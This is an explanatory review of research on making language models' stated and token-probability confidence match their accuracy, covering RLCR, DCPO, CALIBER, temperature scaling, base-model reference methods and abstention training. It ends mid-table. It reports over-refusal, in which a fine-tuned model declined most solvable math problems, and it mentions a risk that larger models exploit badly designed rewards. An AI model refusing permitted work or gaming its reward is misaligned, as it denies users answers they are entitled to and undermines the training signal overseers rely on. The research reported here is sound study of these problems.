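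The researchers compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR and with RLVR plus a classifier. The classifier was a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The researchers then tested the models trained on HotpotQA on six other datasets, covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, science and mathematics. They tested the models trained on mathematics on five other datasets.

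| Training | Accuracy, same task | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLVR and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, RLVR and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
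| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On the tasks used for training, RLCR greatly reduced ECE with almost no loss of accuracy. The classifier was better at separating right answers from wrong ones in mathematics, but it needs a second large model and did worse on unfamiliar tasks.

On those unfamiliar tasks, RLCR roughly halved RLVR's calibration error. The base model's ECE was 0.40 on the first group of datasets and 0.45 on the second, and RLCR improved on both figures while RLVR made calibration worse. But RLCR's average gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, at 21 to 25 percentage points, and results varied a lot between datasets. On SimpleQA, where the HotpotQA models got only 12% of questions right, RLCR's ECE was 0.34 and RLVR's was 0.88.

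On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, RLCR did worse than RLVR, with an ECE of 0.30 against 0.09. The RLVR model almost always stated very high confidence, which happened to be close to its accuracy of 91% on this test. The RLCR model was also right 91% of the time, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.09 of its ECE. Most of the rest must have been underconfidence.

The improvement came mainly from the reward and less from the written analysis of doubts. Asking the RLVR model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it, but the analysis lengthened its responses from 113 tokens to 249.

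Damani and colleagues also used the model's better-calibrated confidence to improve accuracy. They sampled several answers to each question and weighted the votes by stated confidence, which was more accurate than a plain majority vote. But on unfamiliar tasks, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* avoids the incentive to answer wrongly by leaving the answer out of the training. The model first answers a question, and that answer is then fixed. In a separate step, the model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and only the tokens of that number count towards the training. The reward is a logarithmic score, limited at both ends so that it stays finite. In RLCR's formula, a logarithmic score could reward the model for choosing a worse answer, but it can't do so here.

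With Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. In the same comparison, PPO-M and PPO-C, the RLHF fixes that don't need an answer key, had ECEs of 0.326 and 0.361.

The strongest alternative was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It had a slightly better ECE, at 0.019, but a worse AUROC, at 0.817. On medical exam questions, which neither method was trained on, the probe's ECE rose to 0.210, compared with 0.115 for *Rewarding Doubt* and 0.448 for the original model. On CommonsenseQA, *Rewarding Doubt* left ECE almost unchanged at 0.293 but raised AUROC from 0.543 to 0.639.

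These models weren't trained to reason with reinforcement learning, so the results don't show whether confidence and reasoning can improve together. Damani and colleagues tried a similar approach on a reasoning model already trained with RLVR, using the Brier score to train only its analysis and stated confidence. On HotpotQA, the model kept its accuracy, and its stated confidence roughly matched how often it was right (an ECE of 0.08). But its confidence barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 compared with 0.69 for RLCR.

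### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

RLCR gives each response a single reward, which affects both the reasoning and the stated confidence. Suppose a model writes eight correct solutions to a problem and states 95% confidence in seven of them and 30% in the eighth. Under RLVR, all eight earn the same reward, so none becomes more or less likely. Under RLCR, the eighth earns 0.51 and the others almost 1. After subtracting the group's average, the eighth scores −0.43, so training makes both its correct reasoning and its overly low confidence less likely. In standard GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation, it would score −2.65.

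Ma and colleagues make a more general argument about this kind of interference. In an overconfident model, more confident responses are usually also more likely to be right, so a training step that makes confident responses rarer tends to make right answers rarer too. They prove that, in this case, the direction that most improves accuracy partly opposes the one that most improves calibration. This is compatible with the derivation of RLCR, which shows that the best possible model is both accurate and calibrated but doesn't describe how training reaches it.

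Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), splits the response in two. It rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and the stated-confidence tokens only for how closely the confidence matches a target. The target is a weighted average of the correctness of this answer and the share of right answers in its group. With equal weights and six of eight answers right, the target is 87.5% for a right answer and 37.5% for a wrong one. The group's share is a steadier signal than the correctness of one answer, while including the answer's own correctness rewards the model for distinguishing good solutions from bad ones.

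Ma and colleagues penalise the absolute difference between the stated confidence and this target, but this penalty is not a proper scoring rule. In the example, a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones earns the highest reward by stating 87.5% confidence, although only 75% of its answers are right. Their proof that DCPO leads to calibrated confidence assumes a strictly proper rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used.

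The method still worked well in their experiments with Qwen3-8B. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.372 after ordinary GRPO, 0.139 after RLCR and 0.128 after DCPO. DCPO was also more accurate than RLCR, at 60.8% compared with 56.5%. When the researchers removed the separation between the two rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

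A model can estimate its chance of solving a problem before it starts, or judge a solution it has already written. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that these are different quantities and need different targets. Its method asks the model for both estimates. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the target for its confidence before reasoning is 75% in every attempt. The target for its confidence afterwards is 100% in the six successful attempts and 0% in the other two. The model receives a Brier reward for each estimate, in addition to the usual reward for correctness.

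Training both estimates from the start did not work. Early estimates varied little between attempts at the same problem, so their rewards also varied little and the other rewards outweighed them. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained only the first estimate for the first 100 to 400 of the 500 steps, then added the other rewards.

They compared the methods by training two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems. The comparison used a simplified version of DCPO that had the mixed target but did not separate the rewards, so it doesn't test Ma and colleagues' main idea. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the ECE of the confidence stated after reasoning, or before reasoning for methods that collect it only at that point.

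| Method | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 30B | GPQA, 7B | GPQA, 30B | TriviaQA, 7B | TriviaQA, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.211 | 0.162 | 0.609 | 0.400 | 0.317 | 0.418 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.029 | 0.149 | 0.130 | 0.161 | 0.144 |
| Simplified DCPO | 0.059 | 0.027 | 0.127 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.119 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.093 | 0.025 | 0.082 | 0.111 |

The mathematics results probably make all the methods look better than they are, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose which saved copy of each model to report. They did not use the other two datasets for that choice, and CALIBER had the lowest ECE on both, though not always the highest AUROC. On SimpleQA, where the models got about 5% of questions right, CALIBER's ECE was still 0.296 for the smaller model and 0.399 for the larger one.

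Another method in the comparison had the model state its confidence only before reasoning. With this method, the 30-billion-parameter model stated nearly the same confidence for every mathematics problem. Its ECE was excellent, at 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508.

The researchers tested whether the targets mattered by swapping them, so that the first estimate learned from individual answers and the second from the group. The swap made ECE worse on all the unfamiliar datasets, though not for the smaller model in mathematics. The second estimate responded only slightly to the solution. On unfamiliar tasks, the smaller model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 percentage points after reaching a right answer and lowered it by 3.6 points after a wrong one.

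### When confidence stays high

Reinforcement learning can only reward or penalise the responses a model produces, so a model that almost never states 30% confidence has little chance to learn when 30% would be appropriate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that, before any calibration training, three widely used models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses.

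They show that the push towards a given confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose the right confidence is 30%, but the model states 95% in 99 of 100 attempts and 30% in the other. The push towards 30% is about 25 times weaker than if the model stated each value half the time.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. The model's stated confidence had mostly shifted between a few high values. The model was 39.1% less accurate on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that a similar reward failed completely. Over 437 training steps, Qwen3-14B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy ranged from 69% to 81%. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly.

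The starting model may therefore explain some of the differences between studies. Damani and colleagues got their best results from a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to use a wide range of confidence values. When they started from Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.34 to 0.23.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues add supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question, attach a confidence target to each answer and choose examples so that every target value appears equally often. The model learns to state its confidence from all the examples but learns reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't imitate mistakes. Across 16 sets of questions, this improved calibration and AUROC for all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried, including RLCR and DCPO, while accuracy stayed similar.

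*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads the model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to a special pair of tokens, rather than sampling a number, and adjusts those probabilities directly. This allows any confidence value between 0 and 1. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration in mathematics and programming than the methods it was compared with.

### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

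Damani and colleagues report that RLCR matches the accuracy of RLVR, but Ma and colleagues report a clear loss. Together with the results of Finlay and colleagues, these findings show that the answer depends on the task.

| Study | Model | Test | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% |
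| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | mathematics | 57.4% or 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | programming | 51.4% | 48.2% |
| Finlay and colleagues | Cohere, 7B | mathematics | 78.9% | 78.6% |
| Finlay and colleagues | Cohere, 30B | mathematics | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| Finlay and colleagues | Cohere, 7B | GPQA | 38.6% | 38.7% |
| Finlay and colleagues | Cohere, 30B | GPQA | 59.9% | 42.8% |

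On the kinds of task used for training, RLCR was less accurate in every row, but often by less than one percentage point. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA test had only 1,000 questions, which gave each model's accuracy a margin of error of about three points, so it couldn't reliably detect a loss that small. But the differences all point the same way, which suggests a small but real loss of accuracy.

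The loss in Ma and colleagues' mathematics tests depends on the baseline. Ordinary GRPO scored 57.4% when they measured stated confidence and 60.4% when they measured token probability. The difference may come from asking the model to state its confidence, which ordinary GRPO doesn't train it to do. Compared with the first figure, RLCR lost 0.9 points overall but was more accurate on three of the five problem sets. Its losses were concentrated on the two AIME competitions. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%, a difference of about two of the 30 problems.

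The programming results are stronger evidence that rewarding calibration lowers accuracy, since RLCR was less accurate on all three tests. Part of the loss could come from how Ma and colleagues ran the training. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can greatly enlarge the penalty on a correct solution with low confidence. Damani, Tan and Finlay and their colleagues all left it out, but Ma and colleagues include it in their definition of GRPO. If they kept it when training RLCR, it may have lowered the method's accuracy.

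The largest drop in accuracy, 17 points, was on GPQA, which the model had not trained on. Damani and colleagues found a smaller drop on GPQA after training on mathematics, from 50.0% to 43.3%. This drop accounts for most of the difference in accuracy between their mathematics models on unfamiliar tasks. But their HotpotQA model was slightly more accurate on GPQA with RLCR than with RLVR, and Finlay and colleagues' smaller model was unaffected.

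Some of these losses may come from formatting errors. Damani and colleagues tested a variant of RLCR with a short stage of supervised fine-tuning before training on mathematics. The model's accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell to 43.8%, partly because it often worked out the right answer but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer space. An extra instruction in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%. Finlay and colleagues' larger model may have made similar errors, because they also trained on problems with numerical answers, while GPQA answers are letters.

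Training can reduce accuracy even when the reward never favours a deliberate error. Tan and colleagues proved that some rewards have this property, but training with one of them, a blend of the Brier and logarithmic scores, cut accuracy on the easier problems in their difficult mathematics set from 53% to 33%. RLCR's reward lowered accuracy on those problems by about two points.

Newer methods seem to lose less accuracy. DCPO matched the better of the two GRPO baselines in mathematics and matched GRPO in programming. In mathematics, CALIBER was less accurate than RLVR by 0.9 points with the smaller model and 1.6 points with the larger one. On GPQA, it scored 58.0%, avoiding most of RLCR's loss. *RL-ARC* (2026), which also uses confidence expressed during the reasoning, aims to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy".

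### Larger models and longer answers

The largest models in these experiments had 30 billion parameters. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* also trained models with RLCR, at 4 and 30 billion parameters, to compare it with a method that teaches models to abstain. Most of the other experiments used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. Leading commercial models go through far more reinforcement learning, on many kinds of task at once, and it isn't clear how the loss in accuracy would change at that scale. A larger model may be better at keeping its reasoning separate from its confidence, but it may also be better at exploiting a badly designed reward, which Damani and colleagues consider a particular risk in larger models.

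All of these rewards also require a reliable way to check whether each answer is correct. The experiments used trivia, multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, where a program or a second language model can compare an answer with a reference or run tests on it. A long answer with several claims would need a separate check and confidence level for each claim. If the checks are wrong, the model learns to predict the checker's mistakes as well as its own.

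## Can a finished model's confidence be corrected?

Developers can often bring a finished model's token probabilities much closer to its accuracy without retraining it, and the simplest method adjusts a single number. Making the probabilities better at separating right answers from wrong ones is harder. Most corrections don't change the text of the model's replies.

### Temperature scaling

A language model first calculates a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before the conversion. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that the same result follows from the probabilities alone:

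$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root, and rescaling gives 65%, 17%, 12% and 7%. A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities instead.

Developers usually choose the temperature T that minimises cross-entropy loss on a set of questions with known answers. Mattei and Loureiro show that, at the best temperature, the average loss implied by the model's own probabilities equals its actual average loss. A model that gives 95% to its top answer on every yes-or-no question but is right only 75% of the time has an implied loss of 0.20 and an actual loss of 0.79. A temperature of about 2.7 lowers its confidence to 75% and makes both losses 0.56. If the model gets every question in the set right, the best temperature is zero, which would raise its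 confidence to 100% on every question. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents this.

The statistician David Cox used the same adjustment in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. Guo and colleagues popularized it for neural networks in 2017, after finding that it often worked better than methods with many more parameters.

Temperature scaling can exactly reverse the effect of post-training if it sharpened all of a model's probabilities in the same way. For example, if training had squared every probability and rescaled the results, T = 2 would restore the original values. Early RLHF models seem to have been close to this case, since Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected their confidence with a single temperature. Earlier tests of gender bias also suggested this, because RLHF models scored much like an ordinary language model run at a low temperature.

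Temperature scaling can't change which option a model prefers, so accuracy stays the same. It also does little to improve the ranking of answers to different questions by confidence. If every question has two options, the ranking never changes, so AUROC doesn't either. With more options, the ranking can change. At T = 2, a 60% answer with three other options at about 13% each falls to 41%, while a 55% answer with one other option at 45% falls only to 53%. These changes depend on how the model divided its probability among the options, and they add no information about which answers are right.

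A single temperature also can't correct opposite errors in different subjects. The overall expected calibration error (ECE) can be zero while the model is underconfident in one subject and overconfident in another, as in the history and chemistry example in the first section.

### A temperature for each token

Most tokens in ordinary text are routine, and only a few carry the facts in an answer, so a single temperature fitted to all tokens mostly reflects the routine ones. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds one small layer to a finished model. The layer uses the model's internal state to predict a separate temperature for each token.

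They trained the layer on instructions with answers written by GPT-4. When the model's top token matched the next token of the answer, the loss rewarded a higher probability for it. When it didn't match, the loss pulled the probabilities towards an even spread over the whole vocabulary. The table gives the ECE of Llama 2 7B Chat on three tests not used in training.

| Correction | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
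|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.298 | 0.221 | 0.507 |
| One temperature | 0.270 | 0.187 | 0.492 |
| A temperature for each token | 0.125 | 0.069 | 0.197 |

The single temperature did badly here partly because the researchers fitted it to general instructions instead of test-like questions. The adaptive method's advantage also depended on its loss function. With ordinary cross-entropy, its ECE on MMLU was 0.226. The balance between the two parts of the loss determines how cautious the model becomes, and a setting that helped on MMLU hurt on TriviaQA.

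Because the temperatures vary, this method can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. The Brier scores suggest a modest benefit. On MMLU, the adaptive method scored 0.227, better than the 0.249 that a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would score. On TruthfulQA, it scored 0.264, still worse than the 0.218 for such a constant. For the larger Llama 2 13B Chat, a single temperature had a better Brier score than the adaptive method on TriviaQA.

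### The base model as a reference

Labelled questions are expensive in fields such as medicine, where experts have to write the answers. A developer can use the base model's probabilities instead, since these are often well calibrated. The developer gives the same unlabelled questions to the base model and the assistant, then chooses the temperature that brings the assistant's probabilities closest to the base model's.

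Copying the base model's confidence to the post-trained assistant makes sense when both models choose the same answer. If the base model is calibrated and gives option A a 70% probability, A is right about 70% of the time, whichever model chose it. When they choose different answers, the base model's confidence applies to its own answer, not the assistant's. Post-training usually makes a model more accurate, so copying the base model's confidence on these questions tends to make the assistant underconfident.

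When the assistant and the base model disagree, the temperature can also rise without limit. Suppose the assistant gives option B 97% and the other three options 1% each, while the base model prefers A and gives B only 20%. Raising the temperature brings B down towards 25% but never below it, so the closest match is an infinite temperature, which gives each option 25%.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* avoids both problems by fitting the temperature only to questions on which the models agree:

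$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0} \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{agreement}} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\|\,p_T(x)\bigr).$$

The method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), reduced the ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086, averaged over the 57 subjects of MMLU. Temperature scaling with labels reached 0.097, but it had few labelled questions per subject. The reference can also be another model's base version. Using the base version of Gemma 3 12B reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

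The same work tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B from successive stages of post-training. Before correction, ECE was 0.149 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 0.251 after direct preference optimisation (DPO) and 0.252 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DACA reduced all three to between 0.046 and 0.060, so a single temperature could remove most of the overconfidence that DPO had added.

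### Using the disagreements

DACA discards the many questions on which an assistant and its base model disagree. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a median disagreement rate of 29% on medical questions and 47% on mathematics problems. When they gradually put these questions back into the fit, calibration improved until about half were restored, then got worse.

*SupportCal* assigns a weight to each question on which the assistant and its base model choose different answers. It divides the probability the base model gives the assistant's answer by the probability it gives its own top answer, and a higher ratio gives the question more weight. Probabilities of 40% and 45% give a ratio of 0.89, while 5% and 80% give 0.06. The method then multiplies this ratio by the average of the same ratio in other base models of similar size. Average ECE was 0.051, compared with 0.067 for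 DACA, over 12 assistants on the medical questions, and 0.057, compared with 0.078, over seven assistants in mathematics.

*SupportCal* also corrects the claim in the work on DACA that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the assistant's top option less than an equal share of the probability. According to *SupportCal*, the best temperature also depends on the assistant's logits for the other options. It is finite if the average of the assistant's logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is higher than their unweighted average. This can happen when the base model's top option is a close second for the assistant.

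*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converted the internal state at each layer of the pre-trained and post-trained models into probabilities for the answer options. When the models agreed on the answer, their probabilities were similar from layer to layer, and the post-trained model was merely more confident at the end. When they disagreed, their probabilities diverged sharply at one intermediate layer.

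Their method, first called Dual-Align and later DiCal, was published in January 2026. The first version still fits one temperature, but it tries to match both the base model's final probabilities and how evenly support for the chosen answer is spread over the layers after the split. The researchers measure that evenness with an entropy, and matching it gets more weight on questions where the split is sharper.

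| Assistant | Uncorrected ECE | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

These results on MMLU are impressive for a method without labels, but its advantage over DACA was much smaller for two other sizes of Qwen2.5. Its ECE was 0.094 compared with DACA's 0.103 at 7 billion parameters, and 0.092 compared with 0.110 at 32 billion. The explanation is less convincing than the results, because the researchers interpret low entropy as rigid, uniform conviction across the layers, but equal support in every layer would give the highest entropy.

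All these methods rely on a small set of answer options. For free-form answers, *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the assistant write its answer, then runs the base model on that answer. The confidence score is the average probability the base model gives to the answer's tokens. To save compute, a second version learns a linear map from the assistant's final internal state to the base model's, so it doesn't have to run the base model again.

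On TriviaQA, the full version reduced the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.173 to 0.031, and the lighter version reduced it to 0.039. The success of a linear map suggests that post-training preserves much of the information behind the base model's confidence. On three harder sets of factual questions, however, the full version's ECE was between 0.19 and 0.30, compared with 0.05 to 0.09 for a temperature fitted with labels.

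### Fine-tuning after preference training

A developer who can retrain the model has more options. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* further fine-tunes models that have already been through RLHF or DPO.

One paper attributes finished models' overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model learns to choose one answer far more often than raters preferred it. The paper argues that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right. The explanation fits the pattern of errors, but the experiments test the proposed fix rather than the cause.

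The work also asks when a model can become calibrated without losing accuracy. It defines a target model as the most accurate one that a given kind of language model can become while having zero calibration error. Let A* be the target's accuracy and A the accuracy of the model in question. The theory shows that, for any A, there is a model with

$$\text{ECE} \le 2\,|A^* - A|.$$

The version of ECE used here averages the error over all answer options. If the target is 60% accurate, a model with 50% accuracy should be able to reach an ECE of 0.20 or lower. Below 60%, a model can in principle reach zero error without losing accuracy. The paper calls this the calibratable regime. Above 60%, perfect calibration is impossible by definition, because otherwise the target would have been more accurate.

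The bound guarantees only that such a model exists, not that every model satisfies it, and nobody knows the value of A* for a real model. The upper regime also describes what a particular kind of model and training can achieve, rather than a general conflict between accuracy and calibration. Model B in the first section had zero ECE, as usually defined, because it always stated its average accuracy, and a model with any accuracy above chance can do the same.

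The experiments used 3,000 training questions from three multiple-choice datasets. The first method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the model only on the correct option letters. The second, regularised CFT (RCFT), also trains it to predict the text of the questions and adds a penalty for calibration error. To calculate this penalty, RCFT sorts questions into bins by confidence and uses each bin's accuracy as the target. The table gives the ECE on 2,000 other questions from the same datasets, with accuracy in brackets.

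| Model | After RLHF or DPO | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 (62%) | 0.113 (62%) | 0.024 (64%) | 0.090 (83%) |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 (43%) | 0.060 (43%) | 0.038 (45%) | 0.047 (60%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 (62%) | 0.067 (62%) | 0.054 (66%) | 0.099 (85%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 (63%) | 0.080 (63%) | 0.065 (65%) | 0.098 (83%) |

CFT had the lowest ECE for every model and slightly raised accuracy, which supports the claim that preference-trained models usually have room to improve. GPT-4 rated the retrained models' answers about as highly as the originals, so the retraining did not undo the preference training.

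RCFT's large gains in accuracy did not carry over to ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions outside the training data, where Llama's accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. CFT's advantage in calibration also shrank there. Plain temperature scaling had a lower calibration error for Vicuna (0.022 compared with 0.033) and a marginally lower one for Llama, while CFT was clearly better for the other two models.

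The penalty can't be used alone. In a further test with no reward for correct answers, the model drifted to random guessing, with 25% accuracy and almost no calibration error.

### Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning

In March 2026, Xie, Liu and Yao of Amazon reported a larger improvement from SFT in *Know When You're Wrong*. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). They trained three copies on the same data for 1,600 steps each, one with SFT, one with more GRPO and one with DPO.

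The data came from seven tasks, including news classification, common sense, trivia and mathematics. On tasks with fixed options, confidence was the option's share of the probability. For free-form answers, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
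| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| More GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

More reinforcement learning did not worsen calibration, although the theory might lead one to expect it would. But the starting model already had the effects of reinforcement learning, so the experiment mainly shows that SFT can repair those effects. The researchers attribute the small drop in ECE after GRPO to higher accuracy, and AUROC hardly changed.

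SFT, by contrast, improved the ranking of answers, which temperature scaling can barely do. The likely reason is that the training data included questions about whether answers were correct. Cross-entropy favours an accurate probability of "Yes", whereas rewarding only correct verdicts favours always giving the likelier verdict. On trivia, the models trained with GRPO and DPO behaved much like this, with confidence jumping from low to high at around 50% accuracy.

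Zhu and colleagues found that SFT on general instructions usually harmed calibration. The difference in training data helps explain why the result here differed, since the kind of loss was the same. This model learned from the tasks on which the researchers later tested it, so its ECE of 0.034 is probably close to the best case.

The source of the example answers mattered too. Fine-tuning the model on the original solutions to grade-school mathematics problems lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning it on correct solutions it had generated itself raised accuracy to 94.6%. Even so, accuracy on trivia without supporting documents fell from 54.2% to 52.5%.

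The retrained (SFT) model's confidence was more useful for deciding when a lookup was needed. The researchers built a system that looked up documents whenever confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had intermediate confidence. With the retrained model, the share rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 70%, the system looked up documents for 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking them up every time.

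### From a corrected number to an answer

Users of commercial models often can't apply these corrections. Temperature scaling and DACA require the probabilities of the answer options, which many developers withhold. Adaptive temperatures and the version of *BaseCal* that uses less compute require the model's internal state, and fine-tuning requires the model itself. Developers have all of this, so the lack of access mainly limits outside researchers and customers.

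A correction fitted to one kind of question may fail on another. Guo and colleagues assumed that the questions used for fitting would resemble those in later use. When Tan, Yang and colleagues fitted a temperature for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of factual questions and applied it to another, ECE was worse by 0.089 on average. The version of *BaseCal* that needs less computation had almost no increase in error when they applied it to a different set, but its error was already much higher. A rough calculation from the published averages gives it an ECE of about 0.20 on unfamiliar sets, compared with about 0.15 for the transferred temperature.

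Most of these tests used short answers, so it is also hard to predict how the corrections would work for reasoning models. A base model is a doubtful reference for long reasoning, since Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models become underconfident when they work through math problems step by step.

Users may never see the corrected token probabilities, even if the correction is perfect. Generating text at the higher temperature would make the model pick its less likely options more often. In the four-option example, it would write its preferred answer 65% of the time instead of 90%, and would usually be less accurate. Developers therefore have to keep the corrected probability as a separate score and let the model write its answer as before.

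An application can show that score to the user or use it to trigger a search or a warning. If it does neither, the user sees the same unhedged sentence whether the score is 95% or 55%. Temperature scaling doesn't correct the confidence a model states when the user asks how sure it is. Training with rewards for stated confidence changes that answer directly.

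## Can a model be trained to say that it does not know?

Developers can train a model to say that it does not know far more often, and in the best experiments most of these responses replace wrong answers. The model usually loses some right answers too, and a badly chosen reward can make it decline to answer almost every question.

Researchers test abstention on two kinds of question. Some have an answer that the model may not have learned, such as an obscure person's birthday. Others can't be answered as written, such as one that asks how much of a drug to give a dog but omits the weight needed to calculate the dose. A model can detect the missing weight from the question itself, but to decline the birthday question it needs some measure of its own knowledge.

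### Learning from examples

*R-Tuning* (2023) used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers first checked which training questions a model already answered correctly. In one version, they replaced the answers to the other questions with a refusal. The main version kept the correct answers and trained the model to add whether it was sure of them. The refusing version declined unanswerable questions at a very high rate, while ordinary fine-tuned models rarely did.

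Examples of refusal can teach a model to refuse in general. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, fine-tuned a model on such examples as a comparison for their own method. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the target to "I don't know" if none was right. The resulting model declined 91.3% of grade-school mathematics problems, which were not part of the training. The original model had solved 83.0%, so the retrained model declined at least 74% of the problems despite the original having solved them. The refusal examples were only part of the cause, because the same fine-tuning without them produced a model that solved just 16.3%.

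### One training step with three outcomes

Reinforcement learning can instead reward abstention according to how well the model currently answers each question. Suppose a model answers one question eight times, giving two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The table shows the result for a right-or-wrong reward and for one that treats "I don't know" as a third outcome.

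| Reply | Number | Right-or-wrong reward | Compared with average | Three-outcome reward | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | +1 | +1.375 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.625 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.375 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the average reward is 0.25, and training discourages the abstention as much as each error. With the three-outcome reward, the average is (2 − 5)/8 = −0.375. The abstention now scores above average, so training makes it more likely, though it still favours the right answers most. Standard GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the difference but not its sign.

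If five answers were right and two wrong, the average reward would be +0.375 and training would discourage the abstention. The three-outcome reward therefore favours abstaining only where wrong answers outnumber right ones. Wei and colleagues say that every group containing a right answer penalises abstention, but the group in the table is a counterexample.

*TIAR* (2026) replaces the fixed reward of 0 for abstaining with 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempted answers that are correct. In the example, p is 2/7, so "I don't know" receives a reward of 0.43 and its advantage over the average doubles to 0.75. The change strengthens the push towards abstaining but leaves the break-even point at 50%.

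### What the three-outcome reward achieves

Wei and colleagues trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows averages across all four sets when the models had to answer from memory.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B: right | Wrong | Declined | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
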